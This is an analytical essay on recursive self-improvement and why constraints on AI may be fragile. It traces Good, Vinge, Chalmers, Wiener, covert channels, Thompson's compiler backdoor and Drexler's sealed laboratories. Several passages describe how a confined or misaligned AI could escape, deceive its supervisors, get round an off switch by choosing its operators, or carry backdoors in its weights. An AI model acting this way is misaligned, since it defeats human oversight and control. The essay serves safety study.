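# Recursive self-improvement and the Singularity as an argument that constraints on powerful technology are fragile

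## What the argument claims

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which is in turn better at building the next one. Some writers on AI think this process could carry machines far past human ability, and several of them conclude that constraints on the technology might work well for years and then fail because the technology improved while the constraints stayed the same. In this debate, a "constraint" is anything people use to limit what a technology does, whether a physical barrier, a rule in the machine's own design, a human supervisor or a law.

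The argument has four premises:

1. People or machines can use intelligence to raise intelligence.
2. The gains compound: each improvement makes the next one larger, or quicker to reach.
3. People design constraints for a given level of ability.
4. The technology will outgrow those constraints before people can revise them.

The conclusion is that constraints on a technology that can improve itself are fragile. The fact that a constraint has held so far is poor evidence that it will still hold after a few more rounds of improvement.

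The statistician I. J. Good set out the first two premises in a 1965 paper, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used them in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) to argue that people could not confine a superhuman machine. Premise 1 is modest on its own, since schools and notebooks already do something like it. Intelligence amplification generally means raising problem-solving ability by technical means, including drugs, brain implants and machines, though Vinge used the phrase only for humans and computers working together. Most of the debate is about machines, and the philosopher David Chalmers gives a reason in *The Singularity* (2010). An enhanced brain still has a biological core, which limits how fast it can run and perhaps how far anyone can redesign it.

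Chalmers considers premise 2 the crucial assumption. He calls it the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this is right, a machine slightly better than its makers at designing machines can make one slightly better than itself, and so on. His argument ends with the arrival of superintelligence, which he describes as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Reaching a conclusion about constraints also requires premises 3 and 4.

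### Mechanism, process and outcome

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three terms that are often used as synonyms: recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process it might drive, and a singularity is the supposed end state. Good used "intelligence explosion" to mean a very rapid rise in machine intelligence. Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, for a quantity that rises to infinity in finite time.

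Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, much as fission happens in reactors as well as in bombs. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term even for cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. That definition is too broad for premise 2. Zhang and colleagues use an older distinction between weak self-improvement, where a system gets better within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement, where the method of improving also gets better. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. They say an agent that corrects its answer during one task but keeps nothing has improved only locally. In their account, recursive development begins when a system changes the procedures that generate,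 judge or admit its future updates.

### Four kinds of constraint

Confinement restricts a system's contact with the outside world to approved channels. Built-in rules are part of the system's design, goals or training, like the speed limiter in a lorry's engine. Human oversight allows a person to watch the system and step in. Laws and agreements bind the people who make or use the technology, as speed limits bind drivers.

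Oversight requires more than having a supervisor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that a reviewer needs information good enough to judge by, enough time to weigh it, the right to step in and a way to change what happens next. A driving instructor with her own brake pedal has all four. Without the pedal, she could still supervise the learner, but she could only shout instructions and could not stop the car herself.

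Each of these constraints depends on an assumption about what people are able to do. The visiting room works as long as the prisoner cannot persuade the guard to let him out, and the limiter works as long as the driver cannot reprogram it. The instructor is useful as long as she reads the road better than the learner. Speed limits work where the police can catch enough of the people who break them.

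American rules for child-resistant packaging set thresholds for tests on children and adults. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85% of the children tested must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten. At least 90% of adults must open it within five. The cap stops children only while they lack the ability to open it, and every child outgrows it. People accept this partly because it takes years and partly because by then the child knows what medicine is for. Neither reason automatically applies to a self-improving machine, which might outgrow its constraints in months and might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims that differ from those its developers intended.

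### Speed and strength

Premise 4 combines two claims that people often treat as one. The speed claim is that capabilities will grow faster than people can revise constraints. The strength claim is that constraints designed by less capable minds will not restrain a much more capable one, however much time there is.

Either could be true without the other. Suppose a locksmith can defeat any tool that burglars now own, but needs two months to design each new lock, while the burglars change their tools every six weeks. Each lock would work against the tools it was designed for, but the burglars would have replaced them by the time it was ready. A pause of a few weeks in each round would put the locksmith ahead. If the burglars instead took ten years over each new tool, but the tools depended on physics the locksmith couldn't follow, he would have plenty of time but no idea how to design a lock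 against them. Vinge raises a version of this second case when he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of "doggy living", would arrive at any human insight.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* states the strength claim most plainly. It says that rules or filters laid over a superintelligence's goals are nearly certain to fail because they "pit human design skills against superintelligence". If people stop the system from deleting a rule, it could build a new machine that lacks the rule, or fool them into removing it. Chalmers takes a similar view of confinement. He thinks it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence that wants to get out, but he expects that people could study earlier and weaker systems inside a virtual world, at least initially. So the strength claim concerns a wide gap in ability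 between the system and people, and it is hard to say how wide.

"Speed" can mislead here, because it can also mean how fast a mind thinks. In another of Vinge's examples, a confined mind thinks a million times faster than its keepers and comes up with advice for them that sets it free. The mind's abilities don't grow in this example, so it is evidence about strength.

The two claims require different remedies. If only the speed claim is true, going slower is enough. If the strength claim is true, delay helps only if people use it to find a different sort of constraint or to raise their own abilities. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a theoretical study of AI systems that direct their own evolution, concludes that when the test for an improvement does not match what people want, a more effective search raises the measured score sooner without producing the desired behaviour. Slowing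 that search would postpone the problem but leave the faulty test in place.

### A check that takes two months

An invented example shows what the speed claim depends on. A company builds an AI system in 6 months. That system helps build a second in 3 months, the second helps build a third in 1.5 months, and the third helps build a fourth in 0.75 months. The time from one system to its successor is the generation time. Every system needs its own safety check because, as Gong and colleagues note, an update can make a model more capable while weakening a safeguard that used to work. The check always takes 2 months and starts on the day the system is ready.

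| Generation | Months to build | Ready at month | Check ends at month | Successor ready at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11.25 | 13.25 | 11.625 |

The first system passes its check a month before the second is ready. The third is ready half a month before the check on the second ends, and every later system is also ready before the check on its predecessor ends. Hiring more checkers would not help, because the table is already based on any number of checks running at once. Each generation takes half as long to build as the one before, so the building times 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … never add up to more than 12 months, however many generations there are. Every system in the endless series would therefore be built before the third passes its check at month 12.5.

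The speed claim does not require infinitely many generations in a year, which no real process would get through. If the generation time fell to one month and stayed there, every check would still be late. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a study of growth models, includes a similar worked case in which capability no longer goes to infinity and oversight still fails to keep pace with it.

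If the generation time stays fixed at 6 months, systems are ready at months 6, 12 and 18, their checks end at months 8, 14 and 20, and the checkers have four months free in every round. This holds however large the gains are. If each system were twice as capable as the last, ten years would bring twenty doublings, roughly a millionfold rise, without a single late check. This assumes, generously, that the twentieth system takes no longer to check than the first. Ord also proves that with a fixed generation time there can be no singularity in the mathematical sense, no matter how much each round adds. The generation time and the checking time determine whether the checks arrive in time, but whether a check written for the first system would find anything wrong with the twentieth depends on the systems' strength.

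Sienicki and Sienicki call the mismatch in the table "control lag", meaning that consequential changes to deployed systems come at shorter intervals than people need to assess and answer them. They add that a lag does not show that safeguards fail, since existing restrictions may cover the change, and deployment can wait. If the company in the example lets no system work on a successor until it has passed its check, each round lasts as long as the building and the checking together, which is 8 months, then 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and never less than 2. Four generations then take 19.25 months with their checks, whereas the unchecked company had its fourth system at 11.25 months. The speed claim therefore assumes that somebody will decide not to wait. Chalmers expects financial, intellectual or military competition to push developers towards ignoring constraints that slow them down.

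### What would count against the premises

Chalmers notes that premise 1 would fail if human intelligence were already close to the highest possible, or if greater intelligence did not make a system better at designing intelligent systems. He finds the first possibility hard to believe, because it would be surprising if evolution had reached an upper bound so recently.

Shrinking gains are a more serious threat, and they would count against premise 2. Chalmers gives the case where a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would never exceed about 21%. He doubts that returns would fall off like this, since small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. That is suggestive at best, because a comparison between Turing and an average person is weak evidence of how hard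 the tenth redesign of a machine would be. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models compounding as depending on three things that could be measured: how much of each gain gets back into research, after what delay, and how quickly further progress becomes harder. If a laboratory's AI produced many results that failed evaluation or never reached the next system, its gains would compound little despite extensive automation.

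A critic could challenge premise 3 with a constraint whose strength does not depend on how capable the constrained system is. A mathematical proof that a system and all its successors will keep certain benign values would qualify. Chalmers treats such a proof as an ideal to aim for, though he thinks it optimistic to expect the first such systems to come with one. Perfect isolation might also qualify, but he points out that a system is useless to people unless they can at least observe it, and observing it lets information out. A less demanding possibility is that the abilities that compound are not the ones needed to escape the constraint. Chalmers allows that programming skill could soar without much gain in, say, the ability to solve social problems. A machine that wrote ever better code but grew no better at deceiving its supervisors would leave one part of oversight about as strong as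 before, even if it could break through technical barriers.

Premise 4, read as the speed claim, is the easiest to test because it compares two intervals. Slow, visible progress in AI would be one kind of evidence against it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a view on which AI speeds up its own development slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically, with observable effects at each stage and years to adapt. The paper also describes a view on which bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory could put a decade or more between fully automated research and superintelligence. A two-month check would be quick compared with AI progress on either view.

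The other kind of evidence would be checks that speed up along with the systems. If the checking time in the halving example also halved, from 2 months to 1 to 0.5, every check would end before the successor was ready. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe how something like this might happen. They define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and they expect automation to narrow the gap in some ways and widen it in others. AI could free researchers' time for oversight, leave detailed logs of its work and power new checking tools. It could also produce more code and more decisions than anyone can review, while researchers lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. Ord expects capabilities to speed up relative to safety research and to society's ability to respond. Chan and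 colleagues leave open which effects will be larger and propose measurements, including how researchers divide their time and how often errors in AI-made work escape review.

None of those measurements would settle the strength claim. More telling evidence would be a check that was designed for one generation of systems and still caught serious faults several generations later, in systems clearly more capable than the people who wrote it.

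## 1951 to 1984: machines that design machines, and programs that cannot be trusted

Between 1951 and 1984, two groups worked out parts of this argument while taking little notice of each other. A few mathematicians speculated about what would happen if a machine became better than people at designing machines, though nobody could yet build such a machine. Computer security specialists asked how to run a program safely without trusting whoever wrote it. They had real systems to break into, and they formed the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail, which later writers called the security mindset.

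### The idea of a runaway

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society* (Turing, 1951). He described how computers might learn and improve, and thought they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The blogger lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on dangerous AI, also quotes Turing's conclusion that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

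In 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann was studying automata that build other automata. He argued that automata below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler ones, while above that level each can build a more complex one, and the process can become "explosive". Von Neumann was writing about complexity and did not mention intelligence, but his argument has the same structure as premise 2.

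I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the Second World War, applied the idea to intelligence. In a report for IBM, Good (1959) imagined people building a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and having it design a better one. An "explosion" would clearly follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he thought, was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

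On the same page, Good made an early form of the speed claim. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He proposed starting early with cruder methods, simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

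In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a route to the first such machine. Engineers would begin by building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to build one with that of a human baby. For slightly more, they could build a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

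His best-known version is a single paragraph in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The reasoning has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
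4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 is fairly secure. If people designed the first machine, and it is far better than people at designing machines, it can presumably improve on their work, including its own design. Step 4 needs a further premise, because the definition in step 1 compares the machine with people and leaves open how much better each new machine would be than the one before it. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he needed something like Chalmers's proportionality thesis to rule out shrinking gains, and he did not argue for it.

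In 1962 he allowed that machines might never get beyond storing and retrieving information, in which case the best hope of explosive progress would be specially bred human geniuses. He considered it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. Such a ceiling would prevent anyone from building an ultraintelligent machine, which is a different worry from gains shrinking after one is built. An editor's note at the end of the chapter comes closer to the second worry, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

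Good also said little about how people would reach step 1. He thought it "fairly probable" that if they could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. In 1965 he put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century at better than even. He was wrong about the date, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

### Keeping the machine under control

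In another warning from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing mentioned the simplest constraint, an off switch. He imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) why a switch might not be enough. The operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work well but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. When a machine processes data faster than people can follow, they may find out too late that they should have stopped it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle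 factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner could go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he can't sell, before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier.

The bottle factory acts quickly but doesn't improve. Wiener came closer to the speed claim when he wrote that our understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance if we want to prevent disasters. He already had a small example of performance getting ahead in IBM's draughts-playing programs, which after 10 to 20 hours of play and training could beat the person who had programmed them.

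Wiener also made a version of the strength claim. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but he argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. This argument is incomplete when applied to machines, because a slave has wishes of his own and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would. But his other examples don't require a machine with wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

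Good's answer to the problem of control was the docility condition in step 5, which is odd. People have less need of a docile machine's advice about how to control it, and the advice is worthless if the machine is not docile, which people may not be able to tell. The condition makes most sense for a machine that is docile now but might not stay so, or whose successors might not be, since its advice could help people control it or its successors later. Vinge later complained that Good had not pursued the idea's most disturbing consequence, that the machine he described would not be anybody's tool.

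That criticism fits the 1965 paper better than Good's later work. Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. A passage from the same year, which lukeprog reproduces, describes how such a machine could get round an off switch by giving advice. It could recommend who should operate it, choosing older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs, and suggest paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

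Despite all this, the 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good hardly argued for this claim. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He also suggested, not very seriously, that it might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world. He added that this value might be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

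Good later changed his mind. He said so in an autobiographical note that he wrote in the third person in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award. The filmmaker James Barrat quotes the note in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, and Barrat got his copy from Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton. This is a single source, but Barrat quotes the document directly, and Pendleton had told him about the change of mind before she found it. Good's reason assumes that somebody will decide not to wait, and the speed claim relies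 on the same assumption.

### Programs that leak

In the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once, so one person's program might run on the same machine as another person's private data. Suppose a company wants to use a tax program that somebody else wrote. The program has to read the company's accounts, but the company wants to be sure it won't pass them to the program's author. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) defined the task as running a program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

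The operating system can block the obvious leaks, such as the tax program saving the accounts in a file that its author can read later, or sending him a message. But Lampson also listed leaks that use features with no apparent connection to communication. Some systems lock a file while a program is reading it, so that no other program can change it. The tax program could open a certain file at an agreed moment to signal a 1, or leave it closed to signal a 0. The author's own program would try to write to the file at that moment, and the attempt would fail if the file was open. By repeating this, the two programs could transmit all the accounts, although the tax program had only read files. The tax program could also vary how heavily it used the machine, and a second program could detect the effect.

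Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, meaning a channel not intended to carry information at all. Even the total on the bill for using the program could encode a message.

Each leak may be fixable. Lampson proposed fixing the file lock by giving the confined program its own copy of the file whenever another program wanted to write to it. But designers have to list every channel before they can block them all, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* suggests that covert channels are so hard to remove because they are typically side effects of trusted software working properly. Programs that share a machine affect one another, and sharing makes the machine economical. Course slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 paper by Lipner, who thought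 that designers could close the other kinds of channel without giving up much, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

This supports part of the case against confining AI, and it doesn't assume a superior mind, because an ordinary programmer could use the file lock. However, Lampson's leaks need an outside accomplice who knows where to look, and they let information out without giving the program any new power to act. An AI system with no accomplice would gain little from a file lock. The approved channel would be more useful to it, because people read its output there and may act on it.

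When specialists did find a flaw, the usual response was to fix it and look for the next one. Landwehr (1994) describes this approach, known as "penetrate and patch", as unending in most cases, since more flaws always seemed to appear. Some repairs introduced new flaws, and analysts found other flaws they could not repair. A report from the National Bureau of Standards (1976), the American government's measurement laboratory, noted that the same flaw tended to recur in different systems.

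These failures are some evidence that a constraint's past success is a poor guide to its future. Patching a known flaw reveals little about the flaws nobody has found. The attackers did not have to become more intelligent each year, and giving the defenders more time to patch did not solve the problem, so the speed claim was not needed to explain why these systems stayed insecure. Still, this record covers one method applied to large and complicated programs, and it doesn't show that every method would fail.

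Paul Karger and Roger Schell had also found a problem that patching could not fix. In *Thirty Years Later*, they looked back on an evaluation of Multics, an operating system that was more secure than others of its time but still had significant vulnerabilities. They considered the individual flaws much less important than the demonstration that malicious software could subvert the system's protection from within.

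### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made one form of this subversion famous when he accepted the Turing Award, computer science's top prize. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he said he had first read of the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics. NYU's *Class 25* lecture notes (2025) identify Karger and Schell as the earlier source and give their name for the attack, a "compiler trap door".

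Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler is a program that turns source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so programmers use the previous version of the compiler to compile the source code for each new one.

Thompson began with a harmless case in which programmers want the compiler to recognise the symbol `\v` as a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The old compiler does not recognise the symbol, so they have to write the number 11 into the new source code. Once they have built a compiler from that source, they can replace the number with `\v`, because the new compiler already translates `\v` as 11. The number no longer appears in the source code, but every later compiler inherits it from the one before.

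The attack passes on something harmful in the same way. Thompson added an instruction that made the compiler insert a back door whenever it compiled the Unix login program, so that the program would accept a password he knew. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second instruction that made the compiler insert both instructions whenever it compiled a new version of itself. This is possible because a program can contain what it needs to reproduce its own text. After building the compiler once, he removed both instructions from the source code. The source code of the login program and the compiler was then clean, but every new compiler built with the altered one would still contain both instructions and insert them into the next.

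Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He argued that inspecting source code would not protect people, however carefully they did it. He added that he could have used any program that handles other programs, and that such flaws become harder to detect at lower levels of the machine.

According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack inside his own organisation. A mistake in the back door made the compiler's binary grow by one byte every time it compiled itself, and somebody in another department noticed. The people who investigated rebuilt the compiler by another route and unknowingly broke the chain of compromised compilers. According to the NYU notes, the programmer Russ Cox obtained the original code in 2023 and got it working on a simulator. The notes also report that in 2009 researchers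 identified a worm that attacked Delphi compilers so that they would inject code into other programs.

A good reply took two decades. David A. Wheeler published it in 2005 under the name diverse double-compiling, and *Trusting Trust* gives the procedure in outline. It requires the suspect compiler, its source code and a different compiler. For example, suppose the suspect is called Ash and the other compiler is called Birch:

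1. Compile Ash's source code with Ash, and separately with Birch. The two results will probably be different binaries, because the two compilers translate in different ways. They should still behave identically, since both come from the same source.
2. Both results are themselves compilers. Use each of them to compile Ash's source code again.
3. Compare the two new binaries. Compilers that behave identically should produce identical output, so these binaries should match exactly.

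If Ash contains Thompson's flaw and Birch does not, the flaw will pass down the line that began with Ash but not the one that began with Birch, so the final binaries will differ.

Birch must not contain the same flaw. If one person had corrupted both compilers in the same way, the binaries would match and the test would miss the attack. The compilation must also give the same output every time, or harmless differences would look like tampering. And a match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code, which somebody still has to read. Even so, Thompson's conclusion now looks too strong. People can have good reason to trust a compiler they did not write, as long as two separate makers are unlikely to have planted the same flaw.

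### From compilers to trained models

A compiler doesn't become more capable by compiling itself, so Thompson's case lacks the compounding gains of recursive self-improvement, but it does involve one system building the next. If people check the instructions for building the new system but not the system that carries them out, a flaw can pass between generations without appearing in anything they check. An AI system that prepared training data for its successor would be in a similar position to the compiler.

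The case also fits poorly with both claims in premise 4. Reviewers could have read the source code for ten years and found nothing, so slowing down would not have helped them. They needed a different kind of check, not greater cleverness than Thompson's. Wheeler's check works however well the attacker has hidden the flaw in the binary, provided that the second compiler is free of it. It is a modest example of a constraint that does not depend on outthinking the opponent.

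It is much harder to see how to use Wheeler's check on a trained AI model. The blog post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* argues that the code a neural network executes is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that people have very limited control over them. Someone who could alter the weights could plant a back door that responds only to specially crafted inputs. The post's remedy is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is computing by examining its internals.

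Wheeler could compare binaries because the source code specifies what a compiler should do. A trained model has no equivalent specification. People can read the training code and, in principle, the data, but these describe how to produce the model, not how it will behave. If two companies used different AI systems to help build a model from the same plan, they would get different weights and somewhat different behaviour even if nothing had gone wrong, so a mismatch would prove very little. One company might be able to repeat a training run exactly, which could reveal that somebody had altered the weights afterwards. It would not reveal a flaw that an earlier model had put into the training data, because the second run would reproduce it.

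Some of the differences favour the defenders. Thompson's flaw survived because each compiler copied it exactly. Training passes things on less exactly, so an accidental flaw might fade after a few generations. A corrupted compiler could also corrupt the tools used to inspect binaries. According to the blog post, advanced AI systems probably won't be able to hide their weights from a defender in this way in the foreseeable future. The defender would have the right weights to examine, but would still have to work out what they do.

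## 1986 to 1993: Drexler's plan to confine powerful technology and Vinge's reply

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a laboratory that would let out information and nothing else. He meant it mainly for machines small enough to build things molecule by molecule. The proposal was almost the reverse of what Lampson had wanted thirteen years earlier, which was to run a program without letting any information out.

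### Sealed laboratories

Drexler called these machines assemblers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes them as very small, mobile devices that would build things by chemical bonding. Nobody had made one, and the chemist Richard Smalley later argued that they were impossible. But if they were possible, they could build more assemblers. If each took a thousand seconds to copy itself, one assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, provided the raw materials lasted, and any dangerous mistake in the first would be copied into all the others.

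Writers had worried about self-copying machines since the 1910s, according to the survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, but Drexler's book was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular ones. He also expected computers to take over much of engineering design. That would bring new machines sooner and leave people less time to prepare for each one, which is the speed claim applied to hardware.

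The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a 1991 book that Drexler wrote with two colleagues, summarizes two safeguards from *Engines of Creation*. One was the limited assembler, which could make approved products, from supercomputers to running shoes, but neither it nor its products could copy themselves. Inspectors would have to approve a new device before anyone could sell it, after which it could be cheap and plentiful. Drexler and his colleagues hoped that people who could easily get what they wanted would have no need to break the rules.

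The other safeguard was the sealed laboratory, in which researchers could build anything they liked, even something deliberately dangerous. It relied on the walls being far larger than the device. A wall one centimetre thick is 10,000 times as thick as a device one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. The equivalent wall for a person two metres tall would be 20 kilometres thick. A spark of static electricity would be enough to incinerate the device. A researcher in Texas could run experiments in a laboratory in Maine and receive only the results.

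The wall stops matter, but the results that leave the laboratory could include a design for something dangerous. The plan therefore also needed an enforced law allowing people outside the laboratories to build only approved products. In the Foresight Institute chapter, Drexler and his colleagues thought it wise to assume that somebody would eventually get round the rules and make new weapons. Regulation was mainly meant to give people time to develop defences, such as machines that protect ecosystems. They thought these defences might take several decades to develop, or perhaps a few years with help from smart machines.

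### Examining the results

Drexler took a similar approach to AI. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines would be available soon and threatened the human status quo. But he thought that people could restrict such machines, by rules or physical confinement, and then examine and use their results safely.

This is a reasonable idea because people can often check an answer they would have struggled to find. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but checking 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication, no matter who supplied them. People could likewise use engineering designs from a confined machine if they could test them thoroughly before building anything. It would also help if the machine knew little about people, because it would then have little idea how to influence its keepers. Drexler distinguished technical AI, which deals with the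 physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds.

Many useful answers are much harder to check than a multiplication. A new drug might take years to show its side effects, and a large computer program might be too long for anyone to read properly.

Applying the idea of the sealed laboratory to AI also raises a problem, because a mind inside the laboratory can choose what to tell people. With a mindless device, the researcher alone decides what to measure. Drexler's wall let only information through, and Vinge thought that information would be enough for a mind to escape.

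### A million times faster

Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their houses, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over years of their own time, such prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally free them. He concluded that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

He gave only the ratio, but it is easy to work out what it would mean:

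| Time outside | Time for the confined mind |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,500 years |

The last row is there because Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

A mind like this could spend years planning its next message while its keepers were still reading the last one, but the message would have no effect until somebody acted on it. If the keepers replied once a day, the mind would have about 82,000 years to think in thirty days but would get only thirty replies. Thinking faster wouldn't give it new facts about the keepers or the building. If it needed the result of a week-long chemistry experiment, somebody would have to agree to do the experiment, and the mind would wait about 19,000 years of its own time. Critics who commented on the essay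 in 1998 made a similar point about scientific progress, arguing that very fast minds would still depend on slower people and on the speed of the physical world.

All that thinking time would still be valuable in a subject like mathematics, where progress needs few experiments, or to a prisoner who already knew a great deal about people. The readers in Vinge's example have that knowledge and also want to get out, but he never argued that a machine would share either feature. Some of the same critics thought it a mistake to assume that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt, since a machine need not have human psychology. So the example applies best to a machine that is misaligned and already knows a lot about its keepers. Such a machine isn't far-fetched, but this is a narrower claim than one about every fast mind.

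The keepers can also limit how much information they accept from the machine. If they accept only ten yes-or-no answers, it can send at most 1,024 different messages. This limit comes from arithmetic, so it holds however fast or clever the machine becomes. It also makes the machine less useful, because ten yes-or-no answers can't convey the design of a jet engine.

Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that a perfectly isolated system would be useless to its keepers. They therefore have to decide how much information to let out, which Vinge's phrase "limited data access" doesn't specify. His conclusion is much more plausible for a machine that writes long reports every day than for one that answers ten questions. But even a very short answer can do harm if the question is whether to switch off the safeguards, so the keepers would have to limit both the length of the answers and what they use them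 for.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge called the fast thinker an example of weak superhumanity, meaning a mind of roughly human quality that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would mean a mind of higher quality. He found it hard to say what this would be like, but thought the difference would be profound. To show that speed alone might never lead to human insight, he imagined a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years. He added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

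The confinement argument needs only weak superhumanity. A strongly superhuman machine would presumably be harder to confine, but Vinge's example doesn't directly cover one. His larger claims require strong superhumanity. He wrote that a machine like Good's would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that people would have to discard their old models of the world. A human mind running at high speed would be very strange to deal with, but not obviously beyond our understanding.

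It is less clear how Vinge got from weak superhumanity to strong. His best analogy for the coming acceleration was evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such mental experiments faster still. This argument is about speed, so it mainly supports weak superhumanity and leaves open whether any mind could surpass ours as much as ours surpass those of dogs.

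Some critics in 1998 doubted it. They argued that goldfish don't understand us because goldfish can't think in abstractions. People think abstractly and already have general ideas about minds, so they could probably understand a good deal about a mind more capable than their own, particularly if somebody explained it to them.

This is a fair objection to the claim that the future would be unknowable. It gives less reason to think constraints would hold, because the people confining the machine have to understand it in time. A beginner at chess can follow a grandmaster's winning plan when somebody explains it after the game, but by then it is too late to avoid losing.

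The critics had a better point about limits. The laws of physics would bind even a strongly superhuman machine, and mathematicians have proved that the work needed to solve some problems on any ordinary computer grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A constraint that relied on such a limit could survive many rounds of improvement. The difficulty is making sure the machine has no easier way around the constraint, such as a keeper who can let it out.

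### Rules strict enough to be safe

Vinge made a quite different argument against built-in rules. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would therefore favour the more dangerous machines. He never said that a superhuman machine would break the rules. They would work, but people would choose not to use them. This argument is distinct from both the speed claim and the strength claim. It is also distinct from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later objection that a superintelligence would find a way round its rules, which could be true even without competition.

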